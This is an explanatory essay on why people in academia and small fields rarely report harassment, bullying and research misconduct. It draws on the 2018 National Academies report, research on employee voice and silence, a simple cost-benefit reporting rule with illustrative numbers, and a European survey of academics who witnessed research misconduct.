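# Why people do not report misconduct in academia and small professional fields

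## What counts as reporting, and how silence is measured

Most people who experience or witness misconduct at work never make an official complaint. *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review by the National Academies, the body that advises the US government on science, cites a 2016 survey of US federal employees in which only about 11 percent of those who had experienced sexually harassing behaviour took any formal action. Underreporting is a particular concern where one senior person or one funder controls a career, as in many parts of academia and of small fields. Small fields are professions with so few employers, funders and referees that a reputation follows a person to every possible next job.

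How often misconduct happens, how often people report it, and whether a report leads to a fair outcome are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A department may have no complaints because it has no misconduct, or because its staff gave up on complaining years ago. Nor does a large number of complaints show whether a department handles them well.

Misconduct here means harassment, bullying, research misconduct and abuse of position. The National Academies divide sexual harassment into sexual coercion (making a job or grade depend on sexual cooperation), unwanted sexual attention, and gender harassment (insults and hostility towards members of one gender, with no sexual aim). Gender harassment is by far the most common. Much of it breaks no law, since US courts generally require conduct to be severe or pervasive. Bullying is repeated behaviour that humiliates, threatens or undermines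 someone. Research misconduct means inventing data, falsifying results or plagiarising. Abuse of position means using control over jobs, grants, authorship or access for private ends or to punish people.

### From an event to a formal report

Misconduct can be reported by its target, the person it is aimed at, or by a witness. Either has to notice the event, judge it to be wrong, and then decide whom to tell. Telling anyone, such as a friend, a colleague or a counsellor, is disclosure. A formal report is a complaint to a body with the power to investigate or sanction. People stop at every stage of this process, many of them before they consider reporting.

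Many cases drop out early because the women affected do not label them as sexual harassment. More than half of working women describe sexually harassing behaviour at work when researchers ask about it, but fewer than 20 percent of those women call it "sexual harassment". Women who have experienced only gender harassment are the least likely to use the term. Not knowing what the term means is probably a small part of the reason now. In 1980, 54 percent of women in the federal workforce counted a coworker's sexual remarks as harassment; by 2016, 95 percent did. The National Academies conclude that the 11 percent figure reflects reluctance to act rather than confusion about definitions. That seems right for sexual remarks, though it is easier to classify a behaviour as harassment on a questionnaire than to apply the word to one's own supervisor.

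Cases continue to drop out after a person has named the wrong. The legal scholars Peter Siegelman and John Donohue described the same pattern in legal disputes: the people involved never see most potential disputes as disputes, most actual disputes never reach a court, and most court cases settle. Published rulings are a small and unrepresentative share of all disputes.

People also predict their own behaviour badly. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked college women to imagine an interviewer asking them sexist questions. The women expected to get angry, confront the interviewer and complain. In a second study, women who faced such questions in what they took to be a real job interview became fearful, and neither confronted the interviewer nor complained. The interview was staged in a laboratory with students, but the result is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people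 whether they *would* report.

### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Much of the research on why people keep quiet comes from studies of ordinary office life, and its vocabulary fits misconduct imperfectly. Voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it. The term goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 contrasted voice, as a way to change a bad situation, with exit, which is leaving it. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020), in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice*, describe how two disciplines then diverged. Industrial relations scholars study unions and grievance procedures and see exit as the main alternative to voice, while organisational behaviour scholars study individuals speaking up informally and see silence as the alternative. Both alternatives matter in a small field, where leaving a job can mean leaving the profession.

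Silence is knowingly withholding a concern from someone who could act on it. Knoll (2021) points out in *Silence in Organizations* that this definition excludes people who have nothing to say and includes people who agree aloud while privately disagreeing. For example, a lab member who never learned that a colleague invented data is not silent about it.

Whistleblowing usually means revealing an organisation's wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, often an outsider. A complaint to a regulator is both whistleblowing and formal reporting. A tip to a journalist is whistleblowing but not a formal report, because a newspaper cannot sanction anyone. Raising a concern privately and informally with the head of department is voice, but neither whistleblowing nor formal reporting.

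Organisational behaviour scholars generally treat whistleblowing and grievances as separate from voice, which has left a gap in the evidence. *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (Morrison, 2023), a review of 158 papers, identifies the raising of ethical concerns as the field's largest blind spot. The standard questionnaires do not cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud. Findings about who offers suggestions in meetings may also apply to who reports a harasser, but few researchers have tested this.

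Voice, or speaking up, is also a poor measure of silence. An employee can make suggestions every week and still say nothing about the boss's questionable expenses. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.15 between the two, so each accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

### Estimating a reporting rate

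The reporting rate is the share of people who experienced or witnessed misconduct who formally reported it. Complaint files provide, at most, the number who reported. Suppose 12 people file complaints at a university in a year. The reporting rate is 50% if 24 people experienced or witnessed misconduct, but 5% if 240 did. A rise to 20 complaints the following year could mean more misconduct or more trust in the complaints office, and we can't tell which from the files alone.

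Complaints misrepresent the kinds of misconduct that occur as well as how much occurs. Nancy Chi Cantalupo and William Kidder gathered academic harassment cases from lawsuits, civil rights investigations and media reports, and found more physical harassment and more evidence of serial harassers than surveys do. Confidential settlements and nondisclosure agreements keep other cases out of view entirely.

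The denominator therefore has to come from a survey of a representative sample, and the survey's wording greatly affects the result. A meta-analysis by Remus Ilies and colleagues covered more than 86,000 respondents in 55 probability samples. When surveys asked women whether they had experienced "sexual harassment", 24 percent said yes, but the figure was 58 percent when surveys listed specific behaviours and researchers did the classifying. Differences in workplaces or sampling did not explain the gap. Specialists now favour the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire, which lists behaviours and avoids the label.

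The choice between a direct question and a list of behaviours changes the reporting rate even if nobody's conduct changes. If 60 women in a group of 1,000 filed complaints, the reporting rate is 25 percent of the 240 who would say yes to the direct question, but only about 10 percent of the 580 whom a list of behaviours would identify. The list may include minor incidents that few people would take to a formal body, and the National Academies describe it as counting "potentially harassing incidents". But they also cite evidence that women who do not call their experience harassment suffer much the same psychological and professional harm as women who do. Two reporting rates are comparable only if the surveys behind them asked about the same behaviour.

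Results also depend on the period a survey asks about. A question about the past year measures something close to current conditions. Asking about a whole career counts more people, but it includes events at previous employers and misses everyday remarks that people have forgotten.

Survey results also depend on who answers. A survey with "sexual harassment" in its title may attract people who want to describe their experiences and put off people who find the subject painful, and the net direction of the error is hard to know. Researchers address this by placing the questions inside a broader survey on workplace culture and promising confidentiality. Samples recruited through social media or personal networks can reach groups for which no membership list exists, and can show which kinds of people within the sample fare worse. But they cannot provide a prevalence figure for a whole profession,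 or therefore a trustworthy reporting rate.

### Fear and futility

Two reasons for silence recur in this literature. One is fear of retaliation, harm done to someone because they reported. Retaliation can be professional, such as dismissal or a bad reference, or social, such as shunning. The other is futility, the belief that a report would change nothing.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), an early and much-cited paper, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The employees were recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, and 34 of the 40 could recall at least one such time. Their concerns included a colleague's incompetence (37.5 percent of respondents), ethical or fairness issues (20 percent) and harassment or abuse (17.5 percent).

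| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% | 8 |

Adjacent reasons differ by only one respondent, so the ranking means little and the content of the answers is more useful. Respondents could also give several reasons, so the rows can't be added together. Milliken and colleagues coded retaliation narrowly, as the loss of a job or a promotion. More people worried about their standing with colleagues. They saw this as a practical problem because someone with a reputation for being difficult loses cooperation, then does the job less well, and then loses the promotion anyway. A woman in sales and trading explained why she and others did not complain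 about sexual harassment: "In this kind of industry you can get labels very quickly."

Many respondents had learned to keep quiet by watching others. One knew of a colleague who had gone to the boss and got a brusque refusal, and concluded that asking would achieve nothing and look bad. Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 thought coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it.

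The sample was small, young and self-selected, so the 85 percent figure can't be applied to workers in general. Milliken and colleagues suspected that it might even be too low for this group, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

Later work refined the two reasons. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes a field that had converged on two judgements, whether speaking up will change anything and whether it is safe. Researchers have not settled which matters more. SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, points to some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. The meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues suggests that perceived impact is more closely tied to voice and perceived safety is more closely tied to silence.

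### Dependence and a simple rule

People have more reason to fear reporting misconduct when the person who might retaliate controls something they cannot get elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave this idea its standard form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A depends more on B the more A wants the goals that B controls, and less the more easily A could reach those goals outside the relation. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, so power in this sense belongs to a relation and not to a person. A professor may have great power over a doctoral student who wants an academic career and needs that professor's reference, but almost none over a student who already has an offer from a bank.

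Emerson noted that a worker who can easily get other jobs depends less on the current employer. Economists would call the best of those jobs the worker's outside option. In a small field, a worker may have no good outside option, because every alternative depends on the same few gatekeepers, the people or bodies whose approval is needed for jobs, grants, publication or access.

Emerson's theory also suggests that dependence can keep people from even considering a report. People in a weak position often change their own values to make a powerful person's demands less painful to meet, a process he called cost reduction. For example, a student may come to see a supervisor's insults as normal training and so never consider complaining.

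For those who do weigh one, a simple rule brings the pieces together. A person reports if

pB > qL + c

where p is the chance that the report leads to action, B is what that action is worth to the reporter, q is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss if retaliation comes, and c is the burden of the process itself, in time and distress. Futility is a low p. Fear is a high qL. Dependence works mainly through L.

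With invented numbers, let B = 10 and c = 1 throughout.

| Situation | p | q | L | pB | qL + c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many other employers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reports |
| Small field | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | Stays silent |
| Small field, retaliation less likely | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12 | 4 | 3.4 | Reports |
| Small field, no retaliation, action unlikely | 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 | Stays silent |

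The first two people face the same offence, complaints office and odds of retaliation, and differ only in what they stand to lose. In the small field, reporting becomes worthwhile once q drops below 0.25 or, if q stays at 0.5, once the chance of action exceeds 0.7. The last row shows a limit of policies that only protect reporters, because people who expect nothing to happen stay silent even with perfect protection.

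The decision to report depends on a person's own estimates of p and q. Milliken and colleagues compared the choice to this kind of calculation but argued that it leaves out emotion, because frightened people more readily recall evidence that confirms their fear and so overestimate the danger. A reform that reduces retaliation may have no effect on reporting until people believe that it does.

People often stay silent without calculating anything. Morrison describes taken-for-granted beliefs about the danger of challenging superiors, learned early in life, that keep people quiet even when their manager is approachable. The rule also has no term for shame, which can stop a target from telling even a friend, or for loyalty and duty. One man interviewed by Milliken and colleagues felt morally bound to speak to the bosses of a colleague who was being pushed out, but he feared dismissal and did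 nothing. Someone with a stronger sense of duty might have spoken up despite that fear. Counting duty as part of B and shame as part of c would make the rule fit any choice after the fact, so it would predict very little.

Concern for others can lead people to report or to stay silent. Eight of the 40 interviewees kept quiet partly to spare someone embarrassment or trouble. A target may also report to protect the next student, even if they personally lose more than they gain. Under the rule, that report would be a mistake, because B includes only what the reporter gains.

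## The 2018 National Academies report on sexual harassment in academic science

*Sexual Harassment of Women*, the review by a National Academies committee that cites the 11 percent figure for US federal employees, is mainly about how harassment affects women in academic science, engineering and medicine. Part of it covers why so few of them report the harassment.

The committee relied mostly on earlier research, some of it from the 1980s. This research included several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The committee also commissioned new work. In *Consultant Report on the University of Texas System Campus Climate Survey*, Kevin Swartout analysed answers from students at 13 public institutions in Texas. In *Qualitative Study of Sexual Harassment in Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*, Clinton-Sherrod, McKay and colleagues (2018) interviewed 40 women faculty members who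 had experienced harassing behaviour in the previous five years.

The interviews help explain women's reasons, but they are a poor basis for estimating frequencies. The researchers advertised through scientific societies, and 340 women filled in a screening form. From the 65 who qualified, the researchers deliberately chose women from a mix of fields, career stages and regions, including some who had reported and some who had not. Thirty percent of the final 40 had made a formal report, but this is not a reporting rate because it partly reflects how the researchers chose the women.

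The committee sorted harassment into sexual coercion, unwanted sexual attention and gender harassment. A review by Cortina and Areguin (2021) found that this classification has held up in studies of different occupations, countries and ethnic groups. In Texas, 17.4 percent of students had experienced sexist hostility from faculty or staff, 3.1 percent unwanted sexual attention and 1.3 percent sexual coercion. Official complaints, however, most often concern advances and coercion.

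### Reporting rates in universities and elsewhere

The National Academies cite four reporting rates besides the one for federal employees. The two student rates come from the Texas survey and from a study of graduate students by Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd (2016). The rate for faculty and staff comes from Schneider, Swan and Fitzgerald (1997). The highest rate, for employees in general, comes from Cortina and Berdahl's review of workplace research, *Sexual Harassment in Organizations* (2008).

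| People who had experienced harassment | Year of study | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Students, University of Texas System | 2016 | 2.2% |
| Graduate students, one university | 2016 | 6.4% |
| University faculty and staff | 1997 | 6% |
| US federal employees | 2016 | about 11% |
| Employees in general | 2008 | about 25% |

The groups in this table differ in their circumstances, among other things, so the table doesn't show that employees in general are ten times as willing to report as Texas students. About 70 percent of the Texas sample were undergraduates, who can often drop a course or wait for it to end, while an employee may have to work beside a harasser for years. That could make employees more willing to complain or more afraid to.

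The studies also differ in what they count as harassment. The Texas questionnaire listed 16 behaviours by faculty or staff, the first being that they "treated you 'differently' because of your sex". A list that long counts more people as harassed, which enlarges the denominator of the reporting rate. Swartout counted 3,831 students who had experienced harassment by faculty or staff, of whom 240 had experienced sexual coercion. If all 240 had reported it and nobody else had reported anything, the reporting rate would have been only 6.3 percent. We therefore can't infer from a very low overall rate how often people stay silent about the worst conduct.

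The studies also define reporting differently. In Texas, 2.2 percent of harassed students reported to the institution, while 3.2 percent told someone in authority there. A 2005 survey by the American Association of University Women found that 7 percent of students had told a college employee, which may be closer to disclosure than to a formal report.

The 25 percent figure is the least reliable. The National Academies interpret it as the share of targets who file a formal report with their employer. But a task force at the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, cites the same 2008 review for the statement that about 90 percent of people who experience harassment never take formal action, such as filing a charge or complaint. The 25 percent figure may include complaints to a manager. Until the discrepancy is resolved, 25 percent is better treated as an upper estimate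 for workplaces than as a benchmark that universities fail to reach.

The samples also have weaknesses. Only 12.4 percent of Texas students took part. Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd surveyed a little over 500 graduate students, so their 6.4 percent represents at most 34 people. The students surveyed all attended one public university in the Pacific Northwest, and the researchers warned in The Conversation's *Sexual harassment compromises graduate students’ safety* that they could not generalise to other universities. Better samples would probably change all of these figures, but it is hard to see how they could bring any of them close to half.

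### What targets do instead, and what they fear

Most targets respond to harassment, usually in ways that leave no official record. In one of the datasets that the psychologist Vicki Magley analysed, 74 percent of women had avoided the harasser, 73 percent had detached themselves psychologically, and 70 percent had put up with the situation without trying to resolve it. Nearly 30 percent had made up an excuse for the harasser's behaviour. Between 50 and 70 percent of targets seek support from friends, according to Cortina and Berdahl, and about a third talk informally to a supervisor. The National Academies describe formal reporting as a last resort.

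Targets of harassment expect others to blame or disbelieve them, colleagues to shun them, their careers to suffer and nobody to act. The committee considered these fears justified. Social psychologists have found that people react with contempt or laughter to women and African Americans who say they have experienced discrimination, even after seeing evidence that it probably happened.

Two large surveys give grounds for the fear of retaliation. Bergman and colleagues (2002) studied 6,417 men and women in the US military and found that reporting harassment could trigger retaliation, which is illegal. Reporting was also linked to lower job satisfaction and to psychological distress. Cortina and Magley (2003) surveyed 1,167 federal employees and found that those who had lower rank or were mistreated more often suffered more retaliation for speaking out. The people with the least power and the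 most to complain about therefore run the greatest risk by complaining. The committee, citing Knapp and colleagues (1997), adds that retaliation is more likely and harsher when the harasser has more power than the target.

Accounts of retaliation often cite a figure of 75 percent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *75 percent of workplace harassment victims who complain face retaliation, study finds* takes it from the EEOC task force, which took it from a 2003 study, probably Cortina and Magley's. The headline overstates the finding, because the study covered employees who spoke out against any kind of workplace mistreatment, which could include rudeness, and speaking out could mean confronting the offender rather than filing a complaint. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people face retaliation after formally reporting sexual harassment.

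Surveys of this kind can also overstate how much harm the complaint itself does, because someone with a vindictive boss may be both more likely to complain and more likely to get a bad appraisal whether or not they complain. Silence can also be harmful. The University of Michigan's *Rudeness at work*, an account of a survey of about 1,100 employees by Cortina, Magley and two colleagues, describes more depression and anxiety among those who kept quiet about mistreatment.

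The women Clinton-Sherrod and colleagues interviewed expected punishment for reporting at every career stage. A chemist said that doctoral students fear being refused their PhD by whoever has to approve it, and that postdocs fear losing a letter of recommendation or their place on a paper. An associate professor of engineering once spoke to her dean about harassment without making a formal accusation. After she lost a courtesy appointment in another department and its chair then tried to obstruct her review and tenure, she did not report the next incident.

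In these accounts, the fear of retaliation was hard to separate from the belief that reporting was futile. An assistant professor of biology said that her harasser had a big lab and brought in many grants, and concluded that a report "would only damage my career. It wouldn't do anything to his." She thought his value to the university made action against him unlikely and harm to her likely. In the rule set out earlier, a powerful harasser lowers p, the chance that a report leads to action, and raises q, the chance of retaliation.

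Some women had learned this from other people's cases. A professor of physics persuaded a postdoc to make a formal complaint. After a full investigation with several witnesses, the final report cleared the man. The professor now advises targets to avoid formal procedures. One side's account isn't enough to judge whether the investigators were wrong, but the professor believes they were, so the effect on later reports is the same either way.

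A few women reported despite what they expected to happen. Some wanted the harassment to stop or feared for their physical safety. Others wanted to protect people who would arrive after them. One woman reported after someone asked whether she could live with herself if the man harassed someone else.

### What supervisors did when women told them

The women interviewed told a supervisor, chair or dean more often than they used the university's formal process. These managers most often played the incident down, discouraged a report or told the woman to work it out with the harasser. Less often, they expressed mild sympathy but did nothing. A few believed the woman and helped her take the matter further.

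An assistant professor of engineering who was harassed by her chair went to the dean. The dean told her that a university vice president thought she and the chair had simply got off to a bad start, and suggested that she meet with the chair and an outsider. She was too frightened to agree, because the chair was already pressuring her by giving her another course to teach. In another case, a medical resident's programme director left her complaint to the director of the site where she worked. The site director told her she would have more friends if she stopped whining. He then began to give her failing marks, though he had marked her well before.

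A manager may fail to act because they do not know what to do with one person's account of a private conversation, rather than because they are indifferent. *Reject or Protect?*, a more recent study of how organisations respond to reports of workplace abuse, finds that corrective action is unlikely when there is little corroboration, and suggests that this is perhaps the most common situation. A university cannot fairly punish everyone who is accused, but a target who expects to have no witnesses can reasonably expect no action either.

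Women who went through the university-level process had more varied experiences. Many complained of delay, poor treatment and a lack of control or confidentiality. One said that human resources had pressed her to name the coworkers she had confided in, warning that refusing would break the rules and put her job at risk. She said that if something else happened, she would not want to do anything about it. Others were proud of having reported, regardless of the outcome, and one praised her provost and dean of students but criticised an associate dean.

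### One advisor, one laboratory

Of the features of academic science, dependence on an advisor most clearly makes reporting risky. The National Academies note that a scientist's chance of a tenure-track job depends heavily on the reputation of the advisor and the laboratory as well as the university. The advisor may also pay the student's stipend, control the data and decide who appears as an author, a degree of dependence on one person that is rare in other jobs.

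A graduate student or postdoc who wants to get away from a harasser usually has to leave the laboratory. If no other laboratory at the university does similar work, she has to start a new line of research or apply to another doctoral programme, losing years either way. Women in this position often move to jobs at the same level, take lower-level jobs, keep working with the harasser or leave science.

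In a small field, moving to another university may not protect a woman's career. The committee describes specialities with only a handful of comparable training programmes and few jobs, where a woman with a reputation for causing trouble may find that none of them will take her. Someone who leaves quietly can also get a bad reputation. One interviewee dropped out of a major research project because her mentor had raped her. Her supervisors never learned why, and she believed that they saw her as a failure and stopped inviting her to join other projects.

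Informal warnings have a similar drawback. Women tell one another which advisors and laboratories to avoid through what the committee calls whisper networks. A student who heeds a warning may escape harassment, but she gives up any career opportunities that laboratory offered, and the harasser keeps his position. The warnings often came with advice that complaining was pointless.

Dependence on advisors cannot explain all of the silence, because most harassers are not advisors. In the study by Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd, 38 percent of women graduate students had experienced harassment from faculty or staff, and 58 percent from other students. A fellow student does not write references, but someone who does may protect him, and a target who complains about him has to consider what her own advisor will think of the complaint. Separate reporting rates for harassment by advisors, other faculty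 and peers would make the evidence stronger. If dependence is the main cause of silence, the rate should be lowest for harassment by advisors.

### Organisational climate

The committee's central explanation concerns organisational climate, which means the perceptions that people in an organisation share about its policies and practices, including which behaviour it rewards and expects. A climate that tolerates sexual harassment has three parts, which the National Academies take from work by Hulin, Fitzgerald and Drasgow in 1996:

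- people think that it is risky to complain
- offenders go unpunished
- people think that nobody will take a complaint seriously.

The first part corresponds to fear and the other two to futility. A target's estimates of p and q therefore depend partly on her department, since she draws on what she picks up from colleagues and what happened to earlier complaints. Departments with identical written policies can have very different climates.

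The main evidence is a 2007 meta-analysis by Willness, Steel and Lee, which combined 41 studies with nearly 70,000 respondents. It found that perceived tolerance of harassment was the strongest predictor of how much harassment occurred, but this finding does not cover reporting. The committee also cites research linking a tolerant climate to reluctance to report, but that link is based on far fewer people.

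Even for harassment, the direction of cause is uncertain. Many of the studies asked the same people about their experiences and their opinion of the organisation. A woman whose complaint led to no action will reasonably conclude that her employer tolerates harassment, so harassment can lead to the perception of tolerance as well as result from it. In a 1993 experiment by Pryor and colleagues, college men who had said they were willing to coerce someone sexually were more likely to exploit a female trainee after seeing an authority figure do so. This result supports the idea that leaders' behaviour affects harassment, at least over a short period in a laboratory.

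If climate affects both harassment and reporting, it is difficult to judge a reform by the number of complaints. Suppose that 200 people at a university experience harassment in a year and 5 percent of them report it, producing 10 complaints. A reform then cuts the number harassed to 120 and doubles the reporting rate to 10 percent. The university now receives 12 complaints, a fifth more than before, even though fewer people were harassed. The committee recommended regular anonymous surveys for this reason.

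### Proposals to spread power

Most universities wait for a harassment complaint and then investigate it. The National Academies consider this necessary but far from sufficient, since so few people complain. The committee's recommendations include measures to make each trainee less dependent on a single faculty member.

The report proposed giving each student a mentoring network or an advisory committee in place of a single mentor. Several people would then know her well enough to advise her, recommend her and hear an informal complaint. Departments could also review every trainee's progress at a faculty meeting once a year and discuss how to help each one find a job. The report proposed extending these arrangements to postdocs, who often work with one advisor and arrive without a cohort of peers.

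Departments could also pool funds for conference travel and for hiring undergraduate assistants. Universities could look for ways to give research funding to trainees as well as to the principal investigator, the scientist who holds the grant. If a principal investigator lost a grant because of harassment, the university could reassign the money so the team's work continued, and guarantee the trainees' funding in the meantime.

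The reporting rule shows why these might work. With the invented numbers used earlier for a small field (p = 0.4, B = 10, q = 0.5 and c = 1), a target stays silent when she would lose 12 from retaliation. She reports if that loss falls below 6. A second senior scientist who can write a strong reference might reduce the loss that much, even if retaliation remained just as likely.

The funding guarantee addresses a problem that protection from retaliation does not. A student whose stipend comes from her harasser's grant may lose it if her complaint succeeds. Suppose this loss reduces the value of a successful report to her by 8, from 10 to 2. Multiplying by p gives 0.8, which is less than the burden of the process alone, so she would stay silent even if retaliation were impossible. Other members of the laboratory face the same loss, which gives them a reason to discourage her from reporting.

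The proposals reduce dependence within a university, but a harasser's influence over journals, grant panels and hiring elsewhere would remain. Even within the university, members of an advisory committee are colleagues of the advisor, may need his goodwill and may take his side. One biologist who was interviewed looked for someone to talk to in confidence and found a faculty committee, but decided it was unsafe because its members could later vote on her tenure. A second reference may also count for little in a speciality where every employer wants to hear from the same famous scientist.

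Spreading responsibility could also have a drawback. If a student has four mentors, each may assume that another is looking after her. The committee does not discuss this possibility, but a department could probably handle it by naming one person to check on her.

The committee recommended that universities publish how many complaints they receive and what comes of them, offer less formal ways to record an incident, and treat harassment as seriously as research misconduct. It asked legislators to strengthen protection against retaliation and to prohibit confidential settlements that let a harasser move to a new university with a clean record.

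### How well the evidence supports the proposals

The National Academies state that spreading power can reduce the risk of harassment. The evidence for this was mostly indirect in 2018. Steeply hierarchical organisations such as the military have more harassment than other workplaces, but they also employ more men, and male-dominated workplaces have more harassment anyway. In interviews about scientific field sites, published in 2017, Nelson and colleagues found that the well-run sites had approachable leaders who shared out tasks and asked even the most junior student for an opinion. Good leaders may both share power and stop harassment, without the first causing the second. The committee also cites research on egalitarian leadership, but it measured team effectiveness rather than harassment.

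None of this research measured how reporting changes when a department adopts committee advising or separates stipends from grants. The formal recommendation therefore asks universities only to "consider" such mechanisms. The committee also listed reporting procedures and ways of protecting targets from retaliation among the topics that still needed research. A convincing test would introduce the change in some departments before others and use anonymous surveys to measure harassment in both groups. Researchers could then compare changes in the number of complaints with changes in the number of people harassed.

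The committee had firmer evidence for some of its other ideas. A programme called CREW, in which work teams meet regularly for six months to agree on and practise respectful behaviour, has improved civility and reduced absences in hospitals. It was still unclear whether it reduces sexual harassment in universities. Ordinary harassment training can improve people's knowledge of the rules, but studies had not shown that it prevents harassment, and some training had made things worse.

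Universities have legal reasons not to check whether their harassment training works. Training helps an employer show a court that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment, and an employer that found its training useless could not make that claim as confidently. Private universities may also keep research on their own procedures confidential.

The committee defended its use of older studies where it saw no reason to expect the result to have changed. This is plausible for the finding that people with less power suffer more retaliation, but less convincing for the 6 percent reporting rate among faculty and staff, which dates from 1997. Attitudes have shifted a great deal since the 1990s. The share of men in the federal workforce who regarded unwanted sexual remarks as harassment rose from 64 percent in 1994 to 94 percent in 2016.

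Much of the research is also about white women. Of the 40 women interviewed, 33 were white. Studies have found that Black, Asian American and Latina women report harassment even less often than white women do. The committee warned that its proposals might improve conditions only for straight white women.

A later survey of more than 180,000 students suggests that better information alone will not change much. It followed up a 2015 survey by the Association of American Universities. The association's president, quoted by JD Supra, said students knew more than before about the help available after sexual assault and misconduct but still did not use it often enough. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. The president's account is consistent with what an associate professor in geosciences told Clinton-Sherrod and colleagues. She said she did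 not know her university's formal process and could easily have found out, but "just chose not to".

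## Which researchers report research misconduct and bullying

Harassment always has a target who could report it, but research misconduct such as inventing data may not, so reporting it usually falls to a witness, such as a co-author who notices odd numbers or an examiner who recognises a copied paragraph. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, asked academics which cases they knew of and what they had done about them.

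The online survey ran from March to August 2017 at eight European universities with 20,815 academic staff. Senior managers passed the link to their staff, and 1,126 people, about 5 percent, took part. The findings on reporting come from the 194 people who answered open questions about one case they had witnessed or heard of. Professors made up 32 percent of this group but 12 percent of academic staff, while doctoral students and postdocs were underrepresented. Horbach and colleagues ran no significance tests and offered their percentages as patterns for later studies to test.

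Their definition of reporting is also loose. They counted a case as reported if any party responsible for handling such cases received an account of it, which is close to a formal report, but elsewhere they include talking to a supervisor. The questionnaire asked whether the case had been reported and by whom, so some "yes" answers may refer to someone else's report.

| Position | Reported | Told a supervisor | Talked to colleagues | Confronted the person | Saw a constructive change |
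|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 67% | 26% | 7% | 26% | 34% |
| Assistant and associate professors | 37% | 27% | 11% | 24% | 23% |
| Postdocs | 35% | 4% | 35% | 17% | 22% |
| Doctoral students and teaching assistants | 39% | 12% | 29% | 12% | 17% |

Reporting doesn't rise steadily with rank. Full professors' reporting rate differed markedly from that of other ranks, while doctoral students reported about as often as associate professors. By age, the rate was 33 percent among people aged 20 to 29, 32 percent in their thirties, 51 percent in their forties, 65 percent in their fifties and 51 percent among those 60 and over. The youngest group had only about 24 members, so its 33 percent is about eight people.

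Of those with permanent posts, 59 percent reported, compared with 31 percent of those on temporary contracts. Men reported only slightly more often than women (51 percent compared with 45 percent), and nobody mentioned gender as a reason.

### The reasons people gave

Junior researchers most often wrote that they feared for their careers or their relations at work. Their fear extended beyond their own university to the wider field. One man in the natural sciences kept quiet because "my old boss is too powerful in the community". A few senior people were afraid too. A woman in her sixties on a temporary contract did nothing because she depended entirely on a head of department who, she said, was trying to get rid of her.

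Many others expected a report to achieve nothing. A doctoral student wrote that her department manager never acted on any problem, and another wrote that her university had always covered for her boss, even when there were lawsuits. More than half of the early-career scientists surveyed in Australia in 2019 and 2021 also did not believe that anyone would act on a complaint about unethical research, according to Future Campus' *Reporting unethical research* (2023).

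Some people had reasons other than fear or the belief that reporting was futile. Several people on temporary contracts did not know where to report. One respondent kept quiet partly because the study was important to the dissertation of a doctoral student who was short of time. In other cases a professor decided for everyone. One professor told a doctoral student not to go to the ethics officer, because the group wanted to avoid publicity and fix the problem itself. Another doctoral student found her name on a paper she had nothing to do with, but did not have it removed because she decided it was good for her career.

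People wrote much less about why they did report. One doctoral student reported undeserved authorship to an ombudsperson, an official who hears complaints independently of the department. She did so mainly because she was suffering under her supervisor, who yelled at her after hours and pressed her to take part in misconduct. She was met with disbelief, little happened, and she has reported nothing since.

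### What followed

Horbach and colleagues suggest that junior researchers' reports are less likely to lead to a constructive change. Their figures do not show this, because the outcome percentages seem to include cases that nobody reported. In disputes over authorship, for instance, 35 of 49 respondents saw no change, but only 16 of the 49 cases had been reported. If every constructive change followed a report, then about 51 percent of professors' reports led to one, compared with 44 percent of doctoral students' and just over 60 percent in the ranks between. Junior researchers may have seen fewer constructive changes mainly because they reported fewer cases.

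Only people with permanent posts described negative consequences, and only 7 percent of them did. Horbach and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that the consequences people fear hardly ever occur. The people with most to fear stayed silent, so the data cannot show what would have happened to them if they had reported. A survey sent to current staff also misses most people whose careers ended after they complained.

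### Plagiarism and disputed authorship

Reporting varied as much by offence as by rank.

| Offence | Cases | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (inventing data) | 13 | 85% |
| Text recycling (reusing one's own published text) | 7 | 71% |
| Plagiarism | 60 | 63% |
| Falsification (altering data or results) | 14 | 43% |
| Disputed authorship | 49 | 33% |
| Cherry picking (presenting only favourable results) | 28 | 32% |

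Horbach and colleagues attribute this to how clear the offence is. Everyone agrees that plagiarism is wrong, and a witness can prove it by laying two texts side by side. Whether someone deserves authorship depends on what they contributed, which few people saw, and on conventions that differ between fields. In the reporting rule, a contested offence lowers p, the chance that a report leads to action, and a long argument over what the rules mean raises c, the burden of the process. A doctoral student who had seen cherry picking did not report it because it was "not actually forbidden".

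Whether witnesses report misconduct may depend more on how easy it is to prove than on how serious it is. Falsification is among the most serious offences in science, yet witnesses reported it less often than text recycling, which many researchers regard as minor. An outsider can check for recycled text in minutes, but usually needs the original data to show that someone altered a result. The numbers are too small to be sure that this explains the difference.

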